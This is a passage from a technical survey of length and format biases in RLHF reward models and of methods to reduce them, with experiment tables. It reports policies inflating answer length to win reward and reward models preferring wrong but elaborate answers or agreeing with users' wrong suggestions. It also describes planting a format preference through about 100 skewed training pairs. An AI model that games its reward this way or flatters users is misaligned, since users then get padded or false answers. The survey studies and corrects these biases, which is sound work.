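The bold test is the cleanest of these, since removing bold type can leave every word in place. Removing a list or a cheerful opener requires some rewriting, and a judge may score the result lower because it is awkward. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to reduce several biases, favors bold type less than FsfairX does but favors lists more.

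Zhang and colleagues then created a format preference on purpose. They removed every pair containing the pattern from a version of UltraFeedback, added a small number of pairs in which the response with the pattern always won, and trained a reward model on the modified dataset.

| Share of biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
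| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The base dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is about 100 pairs or fewer. That was enough to raise the preference for lists by 20 percentage points.

This shows that a tiny skew can matter, but the set-up makes the skew unusually easy to learn. The added pairs differ only in format, so the reward model can learn nothing else from them, and no other pair in the dataset counters the preference for lists. In ordinary data, the response with a list is sometimes the rejected one, so the same 100 pairs would probably have less effect.

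The preference also carried over to policies. Zhang and colleagues used four of their reward models to rank five responses per prompt from a Llama 3 model, then trained the model with DPO on the best and worst. All four policies used more bold type and lists than the original model, even the one whose reward model was trained without biased pairs. Methods that keep generating and scoring new responses during training amplified the preference further.

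### Correct answers in a plainer style

A format preference does the most harm when it makes a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for this. In one example, a reward model gives a score of 4.48 to an answer that correctly links Schrödinger's cat to quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raises the wrong answer's score to 4.66.

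The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, maths and code, each with a correct and an incorrect response. For chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into good answers and people checked them. For maths and code, the researchers sampled several answers and checked them automatically. GPT-4o then wrote concise, detailed plain-text and detailed Markdown versions of each response. Each version of the correct response is compared with each version of the incorrect one, for nine comparisons per prompt. The two responses have the same style in three comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style in another three, and the incorrect response does in the remaining three.

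These are some of the scores from October 2024.

| Reward model | Style favours correct answer | Same style | Style favours wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the best overall average at the time, but it chose the correct answer less than half the time when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. In maths and code, it did so only 28% and 31% of the time. Its scores imply that being correct raised an answer's log-odds of being chosen by about 1.0, while having the more elaborate style raised them by about 1.1. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did better when the correct answer was plainer.

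Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models are closer to models of style than of substance. That seems too strong for Skywork, which gave the two roughly equal weight. Their rewrites also changed more than style. Correct chat answers average 351 tokens in the detailed version and 40 in the concise one, which must leave out most of the explanation. When GPT-4o removed the Markdown from correct safety answers "without altering the content", the average fell from 385 tokens to 172. Asterisks and headings can't account for more than half of a response, so GPT-4o evidently dropped some content too.

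Some of the preference may be for additional information, much of which could be accurate, rather than for length or formatting. It is still an error for a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

### Searching for shortcuts with UNMASK

The experiments so far test traits that researchers chose in advance, whereas *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both finding the traits and testing them. A language model reads examples and proposes surface patterns, such as a text having more than 300 words, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. The method keeps patterns that predict the label both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. GPT-4o then edits examples to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second model labels the edited text without seeing the original label. If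 the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls significantly, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier relied on the pattern.

The main tests used classifiers that predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral. In one of the patterns, pairs were more likely to be neutral when the second sentence was more than 1.5 times as long as the first. Removing this pattern lowered the predicted probability of "neutral" by 11 percentage points, so the classifiers had learned to use length as a clue. A reviewer read 100 of the accepted edits from two tasks and found that 94 preserved the correct label.

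The strongest correlation was that pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second were far more likely to be contradictions (odds ratio 10). Removing the pattern had no significant effect on either classifier, but the test had only 27 examples and could have missed a moderate effect.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search, without the editing stage, on RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models. In its Ties subset, which is meant to be neutral to length, responses much longer than their prompt were more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 2.0). In the Focus subset, responses of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4).

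They present the Ties result as recovering the link between length and reward that Singhal and colleagues found, but the link in Ties runs in the opposite direction. The practical concern is therefore that a reward model that simply penalised length could score well on these subsets without understanding the responses. This part of the study involves no edits and no reward model, so it shows only that the test data contain a length signal, not that any reward model uses it.

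### Agreement with the correlations

The experiments and the correlations agree best on formatting. Lists and bold type often correlate with winning in preference datasets, and people also prefer the structured version when the content stays the same. The correlation between structure and human choice was much higher in Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs than in the training data, so other differences between the training responses may have hidden part of the preference.

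The correlation between jargon and preference is misleading. Annotators chose the response with jargon slightly more often than not in the training data, but people chose it in only 21% of the rewritten pairs. Jargon probably did better in the training data because it often accompanies expertise, which annotators value. The prompts also differed, and people may tolerate technical terms better in answers to technical questions.

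Simple comparisons and rewriting experiments disagree most about the effect of length. Reber and colleagues compared the average scores of long and short responses, then estimated the effect of length by double rewriting. The simple comparison gave a much larger effect across the reward models they tested, and they suggest that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of such comparisons.

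They tested double rewriting on a classifier that rates the sentiment of film reviews, whose scores should not depend on length, and varied how often long reviews in the data were positive. As the correlation between length and positive sentiment grew stronger, the simple comparison gave a larger estimate of the effect of length, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero.

But the simple comparison is a weak baseline because it averages scores over different prompts, as a pooled correlation does. A within-prompt correlation would be a fairer baseline. The result is therefore strong evidence against pooled estimates of length bias and weaker evidence against the bias itself.

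It is also compatible with the 60.1% skew that Bharadwaj and colleagues found with the same rewriting method, because a reward model can score the longer version higher somewhat more often than not while giving it only a small advantage.

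## Training methods that reduce the reward for length

Developers can try to reduce the reward for length by changing the preference data, the reward model's training, the scores the reward model outputs, or the policy's training objective.

### The 2023 experiments

Much of this work responds to experiments that Singhal and colleagues ran in 2023 with the now-obsolete Llama-7B. They trained reward models on WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD, then used the reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train a policy against each one. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

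To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, they sorted the answers from before and after PPO into bins 20 tokens wide. If bin $b$ contains $n_b$ answers and the average reward inside it rose by $\Delta R_b$, the gain at equal length is

$$\mathrm{NRG} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,\Delta R_b}{\sum_b n_b},$$

which they call the non-length reward gain. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82 but the gain at equal length was only 0.02, about 2% of the total. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, where answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

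The 2% is a rough figure because the WebGPT answers from before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length. In a second run, a heavier penalty for moving away from the starting policy kept the answers shorter, and the share was 15%.

Extra words can still be useful when the share is low. On a WebGPT question about which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups before PPO. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and added a long and partly confused explanation.

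Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards only length:

$$R^*(y) = 1-\left|\frac{\ell(y)}{L}-1\right|,$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the answer's length and $L$ is a target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. AI judges compared the resulting answers with those of the original model, which had no reinforcement learning.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
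| PPO with a reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers, without PPO | 48% | 57% | 52% |

With 500 test prompts per dataset, the differences between the first two rows could easily be noise. So a formula that doesn't depend on the content did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences.

The judges' preference for length can't fully explain why the policy trained on the length formula does well. On WebGPT, that policy won 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the original model discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to become more descriptive to write longer answers. When they removed that penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT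 and 51% on RLCD but hardly changed on Stack Exchange.

They also tried to limit length during PPO by rescaling the rewards, penalising length, strengthening the penalty for moving away from the original model, or dropping very long answers. Several runs failed to improve the reward, and those that succeeded still produced longer answers than the original model. But some of the added length was clearly unnecessary. Rescaling the rewards on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and judges still chose the shorter answers 49% of the time.

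The experiments may also explain how WebGPT's slight length skew produced a correlation of 0.72 between length and score. Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference in score between the chosen and rejected response of each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs it stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. Where the difference was large in either direction, the model usually scored the longer response higher, including when that was the rejected response. A few easy pairs may therefore teach the reward model to rely on length.

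The correlation between reward and length depends on what the annotators were asked to judge. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, probably because refusals are usually short and harmless.

### Balancing and augmenting the data

The simplest remedy is to remove preference pairs until length no longer predicts the label. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by length difference in bins of 10 tokens. If 300 pairs had a chosen response about 20 tokens longer than the rejected one and 200 had a chosen response about 20 tokens shorter, they would drop 100 of the 300. (The counts are invented.)

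On WebGPT, balancing lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is worse than always choosing the longer response. Some loss is unavoidable because the test pairs still favour longer responses and the balanced model no longer benefits from this. But 52.6% is barely better than guessing, so this reward model seems to have learned little besides length.

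Balancing worked better on Stack Exchange, where it reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. The reward model's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 61.9%, but judges preferred the resulting policy's answers to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before any reinforcement learning. A reward model can therefore be less accurate on skewed labels and still train a better policy. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation (0.67 to 0.62).

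Augmentation adds pairs to the preference data. Singhal and colleagues paired a prompt's own response with a good response to a different prompt, and labelled the first as better. These pairs teach the reward model to check whether a response answers the question, which it can't judge from length alone. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell to 0.35, while accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%. The resulting policies beat ordinary PPO 58% of the time on Stack Exchange but only 44% of the time on RLCD.

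A newer form of augmentation uses rewritten answers to target length directly. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) start with a pair in which the reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. They create versions of both responses with different lengths but the same meaning. If more than half of the comparisons with these versions reverse the model's preference, they conclude that length drove the original choice. They then add a training pair in which B is preferred to A′, a version of A cut to B's length.

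The method also trains the reward model to prefer a response over a worse version of the same length, made, for example, by removing details. According to the paper, the full method reduces length bias and leads to policies that produce more concise responses.

The equal-length pairs seem safer than the relabelled ones. A reversal shows that the reward model relied on length, but not that B is the better answer. If the annotator chose A for its content, training on the new label works against that preference. Shortening A may also remove some of the content that made it better.

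### Separate scores for length and quality

Another approach is to let part of the reward model learn the preference for length, then discard that part. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two models together and multiplied their outputs:

$$\hat r(x,y) \propto r_{\text{main}}(x,y)\cdot r_{\text{bias}}(x,y).$$

The main model has 7 billion parameters. The bias model has 560 million parameters, trains at a higher learning rate and receives input with random noise added. These differences should push it towards simple patterns such as length. Only the main model scores answers during reinforcement learning.

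The effect on length was modest. With the BLOOMZ language model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.39 to 0.30. A policy built on Alpaca wrote answers about 15% shorter than those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, and people preferred its answers 57% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The bias model may also have learned more than length. When Shen and colleagues varied the model size, the bias model's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the main model's and reached 66.7%, which is higher than length alone usually achieves.

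*ODIN* (2024) makes the separation explicit. It gives one reward model two output layers, or heads, which read the same internal representation. One head produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. The usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum:

$$\mathcal L_R=-\log\sigma\big(r_Q(y_c)+r_L(y_c)-r_Q(y_r)-r_L(y_r)\big).$$

The prompt is left out of the notation here. A second loss tells each head what to learn:

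$$\mathcal L_L = |\rho(r_Q,\ell)|-\rho(r_L,\ell),$$

where $\rho$ is Pearson's correlation and $\ell$ is length in tokens. The loss is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. A third loss, $|W_QW_L^\top|$, pushes the two heads' weights to be at right angles, so that they use different directions in the representation. Both heads could satisfy these extra losses more easily if the quality weights shrank to zero, so the method also fixes the size of the weights.

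*ODIN* drops the length head after training. This can also remove credit for useful content that makes an answer longer, as can setting the length term to zero in length-controlled AlpacaEval.

The test used OpenAssistant, a dataset in which the chosen response is longer in 66% of test pairs. Kendall's rank correlation between length and reward, which measures how often the two put a pair of responses in the same order, fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

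| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | *ODIN* |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response preferred | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Shorter response preferred | 39.3% | 45.4% |

Even with almost no overall correlation between reward and length, the reward model was wrong more often than right when people preferred the shorter response. This is partly because the loss computes its correlations across a batch of different prompts, separately for chosen and rejected responses, and never directly compares the lengths of two responses to the same prompt. The lower accuracy on these pairs may also be partly legitimate, because if longer responses in this dataset are usually better, pairs in which the shorter one won will be harder to predict.

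GPT-4 judged the trained policies. Because GPT-4 may itself favor longer answers, *ODIN* compares the best policies from each method at the same average length. *ODIN*'s policies scored higher than the alternatives at 210 tokens and above, even though the alternatives included length penalties and had a larger tuning budget. Eight students also preferred *ODIN*'s answers at three matched lengths, though each comparison used only 60 prompts.

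### Length that depends on the prompt

Because the right length depends on the prompt, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, keep the length head and add a third head that reads only the prompt. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), computes

$$r(x,y)=g_q(x,y)+g_p(x)\,g_\ell(x,y),$$

where $g_q$ is the quality score, $g_\ell$ is the length score and $g_p$ is the weight that length gets for this prompt.

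Suppose a long answer scores 1 for quality and 2 for length, while a short one scores 1.5 and 0.5. The short answer wins 1.55 to 1.2 with a prompt weight of 0.1, but the long answer wins 2.6 to 1.9 with a weight of 0.8.

On WebGPT, ALBM reduced the Spearman correlation between length and reward from 0.51 to −0.02 and raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.2%. Bu and colleagues also report that ALBM failed less often than their version of *ODIN* on "length-sensitive" questions (30% compared with 45%) but more often on "length-neutral" questions (47% compared with 39%).

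These names are somewhat misleading because the researchers split the data by the relative length of the chosen and rejected responses, and apparently not by what the question required. The results therefore show that ALBM keeps more of the tendency to favour longer responses, which helps on a dataset where longer responses are chosen more often. They don't show that it has learned which questions need a long answer.

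A test on four Reddit forums gives better evidence of that. Bu and colleagues lengthened the chosen response and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. ALBM relied more on length in forums where people's ratings rose more with length, and it followed this pattern more closely than ODIN did. Four forums are too few to establish how well this works for individual prompts.

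ALBM also produced the best policy in the comparison. Its answers averaged 228 tokens, against 261 for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, and GPT-4o preferred them in 37% of cases and rejected them in 28%. Answers from the policy trained with *ODIN* averaged 206 tokens, and GPT-4o preferred them in 28% of cases and rejected them in 31%. Some of ALBM's advantage over *ODIN* may come from GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers.

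### A curve instead of a straight line

A method that only reduces the Pearson correlation between length and reward to zero can leave a curved relationship between them. If answers of 50, 150 and 250 tokens receive rewards of 1, 3 and 1, the correlation is zero even though length fully determines the reward.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, address this with a second, much smaller network that sees only an answer's length. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model and lets it become biased. The small network $f$ then learns whatever curve best follows the reward model's scores, by minimising

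$$\mathcal L_{\text{fit}}=-|\rho(r,f(\ell))|.$$

The curve they found rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens. After that it flattens, and sometimes falls slightly. In the last stage, the reward model trains to predict people's choices while making its scores hard to predict from length:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{debias}}=\mathcal L_{BT}+|\rho(r,f(\ell))|.$$

The two networks alternate every eight steps. If the reward model starts to use length in a new way, the small network can learn the new curve.

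The first two rows below give accuracy for a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on part of HH-RLHF. The other rows describe answers either chosen by best-of-N selection from eight candidates or written by a policy trained with DPO on the reward model's labels.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the longer response won | 80.7% | 73.6% |
| Accuracy when the shorter response won | 56.9% | 65.7% |
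| Best-of-eight: average tokens | 148 | 125 |
| Best-of-eight: raw win rate | 73.8% | 76.4% |
| DPO: average tokens | 254 | 174 |
| DPO: raw win rate | 61.7% | 67.3% |

The rise in raw win rates is strong evidence that answer quality improved, because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers and FiMi-RM's were shorter. Length-controlled win rates also rose, and results for Gemma-2-9B support the same conclusion.

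However, the small network does not take the prompt as input, so it removes the reward for length whether the prompt calls for a detailed explanation or a one-word label. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may not be entirely independent of length, and that users sometimes ask for longer answers.

### Corrections to finished scores

A developer who can't retrain a reward model can still adjust its output. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) treats each score as a true reward plus a bias that depends on length, estimates the bias and subtracts it:

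$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\hat b(\ell(y)).$$

The more robust version of the method estimates $\hat b$ by locally weighted regression. For each length $\ell_0$, this kind of regression fits a line to the scores $s_i$ of other responses and gives more weight to those of similar length:

$$\min_{a,c}\sum_i w(|\ell_i-\ell_0|)\,(s_i-a-c\,\ell_i)^2.$$

The value of that line at $\ell_0$ is the estimated bias, and repeating the fit at every length gives a smooth curve. Suppose the estimated bias is 3.1 for 400-word answers and 1.9 for 150-word answers. If a 400-word answer scores 5.0 and a 150-word answer scores 4.2, subtracting the bias leaves 1.9 and 2.3, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

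Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 3.11 points across 33 reward models on RewardBench, a standard test set. The corrected scores also produced AlpacaEval rankings closer to those of GPT-4 and people, and using them in RLHF improved length-controlled win rates for several combinations of language model and reward model. The method needs no new data or training, but subtracting the curve may remove some real quality along with the bias.

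A length penalty is a cruder version of the same idea. It subtracts a fixed amount $\alpha$ per token from the reward, giving $r(x,y)-\alpha\,\ell(y)$, and the developer has to choose $\alpha$. In *ODIN*'s experiments, a penalty improved the trade-off between length and quality, but less than the two-headed reward model did. Singhal and colleagues scaled their penalty to the spread of the rewards, and policy training succeeded on only one of their three datasets.

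### Why DPO can favour length

Singhal and colleagues found that DPO lengthens answers too. It increased their average length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

The skew in the data is one reason, and DPO's formula may add another. Its implied reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{\ell(y)}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

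Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of every token in two responses by 0.02. A 100-token response then has an implied reward of 0.2, and a 300-token response has 0.6. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer one a 60% chance of winning, although the change per token is the same. Because the implied reward sums these changes over all tokens, the longer response would instead have the lower reward if the log-probabilities fell by the same amount.

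One remedy is to normalise by the number of tokens. Another, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, is to add a length term to the DPO objective. It follows from the ordinary derivation of DPO if the policy's objective uses $r(x,y)-\alpha\,\ell(y)$ instead of $r(x,y)$. Solving for $r$ as before gives an extra $\alpha\,\ell(y)$, and the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}+\alpha(\ell_c-\ell_r)\right).$$

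The new length term has a plus sign, although it serves as a penalty, because it accounts for part of the preference that the policy would otherwise have to fit. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so the first two terms are zero. With $\alpha=0.01$ and a chosen response 100 tokens longer, the length term alone gives that choice a probability of 73%. The pair then has a weight of 0.27 in the next update, instead of 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter response was chosen.

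Like other fixed penalties, the term penalizes every extra token equally, whatever the prompt, and trains the policy to write answers that are too short if $\alpha$ is too large.

### Newer reward models

Length bias has changed since these methods appeared, but it hasn't gone away. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested an older reward model, DeBERTa, and four recent ones, including the leader on RewardBench 2. They gave each model school maths problems with an incorrect answer averaging 184 words, a concise correct answer averaging 171 and a verbose correct answer averaging 477.

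The next table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer higher than the incorrect one. The last column gives the result for verbose answers after a correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
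| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa favors longer answers. It can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones when their lengths are similar, but it usually prefers the correct answer when it is much longer. The four newer models favor shorter answers, and the AllenAI model is only slightly better than chance when the correct answer is verbose.

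Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers curated to remove a preference for length. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training the same model with and without curation. The verbose answers also came from a small language model instructed to make them two or three times longer, which may have made them worse. On RewardBench 2, the four newer models' scores still correlated positively with length (0.27 to 0.47), though these correlations pool answers to different prompts. The reversal may therefore be specific to padded answers or to maths.

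Earlier experiments provide more direct evidence that a strong correction can go too far. When Singhal and colleagues balanced WebGPT, the correlation became negative. Bu and colleagues used the same method and got a correlation of −0.11, and their policy's answers fell to 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the model they started from.

Fein and colleagues' correction looks for a direction in the reward model's internal state that represents verbosity. They record the state at the last token, $\mathbf h$, for many verbose and concise correct answers, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is the probe $\mathbf p$. They then remove that direction from the state of any new answer:

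$$\mathbf h_{\text{new}}=\mathbf h-(\mathbf p^\top\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p.$$

If $\mathbf h$ is $(3,4)$ and $\mathbf p$ is $(1,0)$, the new state is $(0,4)$. Most reward models turn the state into a score with a single set of weights $\mathbf w$, so the correction subtracts $(\mathbf w^\top\mathbf p)(\mathbf p^\top\mathbf h)$ from the score. It can raise or lower the reward for verbosity, depending on which way the model is biased. This is an advantage over a length penalty, which only favours shorter answers unless the developer reverses its sign.

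The correction narrowed the gap between concise and verbose answers for all five models, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. But removing one direction doesn't always remove all information about length. A simple classifier could still distinguish verbose from concise answers fairly well in the smallest Skywork model (AUC 0.77), but performed near chance in the AllenAI model (0.51). The correction may also reduce the reward for useful explanation.

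Fein and colleagues also found biases other than length. When a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, the reward models were on average 22.6 percentage points less likely to prefer it to an incorrect one. Their choices also depended on where the correct option appeared in a list. Probes removed most of the bias against expressed uncertainty and reduced the position bias in several models.

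Sycophancy was much harder to correct. Even on questions that a reward model could answer correctly without the suggestion, it preferred agreement with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. On a set of maths questions, the probe raised the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%. It also made the model much less likely to accept a correct suggestion when its own answer was wrong. The reward models also slightly favoured or disfavoured the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues consider both biases too complex to correct with a single probe.

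### Results and disagreements

The table compares each correction with the ordinary reward model in the same study. The studies measure correlation in different ways, so only the change within a row is meaningful. The results from 2023 and 2024 are mainly of historical interest because they come from much weaker models.

| Method and source | Year | Correlation with length | Accuracy | Quality of final answers |
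|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing, WebGPT (Singhal and colleagues) | 2023 | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% | – |
| Balancing, Stack Exchange (Singhal and colleagues) | 2023 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70% → 61.9% | Wins 57% against ordinary PPO |
| Augmentation, WebGPT (Singhal and colleagues) | 2023 | 0.72 → 0.35 | 61.5% → 62.5% | Wins 49% against ordinary PPO |
| Two models (Shen and colleagues) | 2023 | 0.39 → 0.30 | 66.9% → 67.5% | Wins 57% against ordinary PPO |
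| Two heads (*ODIN*) | 2024 | 0.42 → 0.01 | 70.1% → 69.2% | Preferred at matched lengths |
| Score calibration (Huang and colleagues) | 2024 | – | Up 3.11 points | Higher length-controlled win rate |
| Balancing, WebGPT (Bu and colleagues) | 2025 | 0.51 → −0.11 | 62.2% → 59.1% | Wins 25%, loses 45% |
| Two heads, WebGPT (Bu and colleagues) | 2025 | 0.51 → −0.07 | 62.2% → 57.9% | Wins 28%, loses 31% |
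| ALBM, WebGPT (Bu and colleagues) | 2025 | 0.51 → −0.02 | 62.2% → 63.2% | Wins 37%, loses 28% |
| Two heads, Qwen (Zhao and colleagues) | 2025 | – | 70.1% → 70.1% | Length-controlled win rate 68.3% → 71.4% |
| FiMi-RM, Qwen (Zhao and colleagues) | 2025 | – | 70.1% → 69.8% | Length-controlled win rate 68.3% → 72.6% |
| Probe, DeBERTa (Fein and colleagues) | 2026 | 0.61 → 0.07 | 26.4% → 24.2% | Best-of-64 maths accuracy 32.8% → 36.4% |

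Two of the methods gave different results when other researchers tried them. Accuracy fell by 8.9 points when Singhal and colleagues balanced WebGPT, but by only 3.1 when Bu and colleagues did. Bu and colleagues started from a different language model, so the near-collapse in the original experiment doesn't seem to be an inevitable result of balancing.

The two-headed method lost 0.9 points of accuracy in the original version, 4.3 in Bu and colleagues' version, and almost nothing in Zhao and colleagues'. Much of this disagreement comes from how accuracy is calculated. In all these datasets the longer response is preferred more often, so a reward model that stops relying on length will lose accuracy even if it measures quality just as well as before.

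A fairer measure gives equal weight to pairs won by the longer response and pairs won by the shorter one. If Bu and colleagues' two groups of questions correspond to these pairs, as they appear to, accuracy barely changes in their version of the two-headed method (58.2% to 57.9%). It rises slightly in the original (63.1% to 63.9%) and in Zhao and colleagues' version for Qwen (68.8% to 69.1%). ALBM still comes out ahead on WebGPT at 61.5%, and FiMi-RM reaches 69.7% with Qwen. Even balancing raises accuracy by a point in Bu and colleagues' data, although GPT-4o judged the resulting policy to be much worse than the ordinary one.
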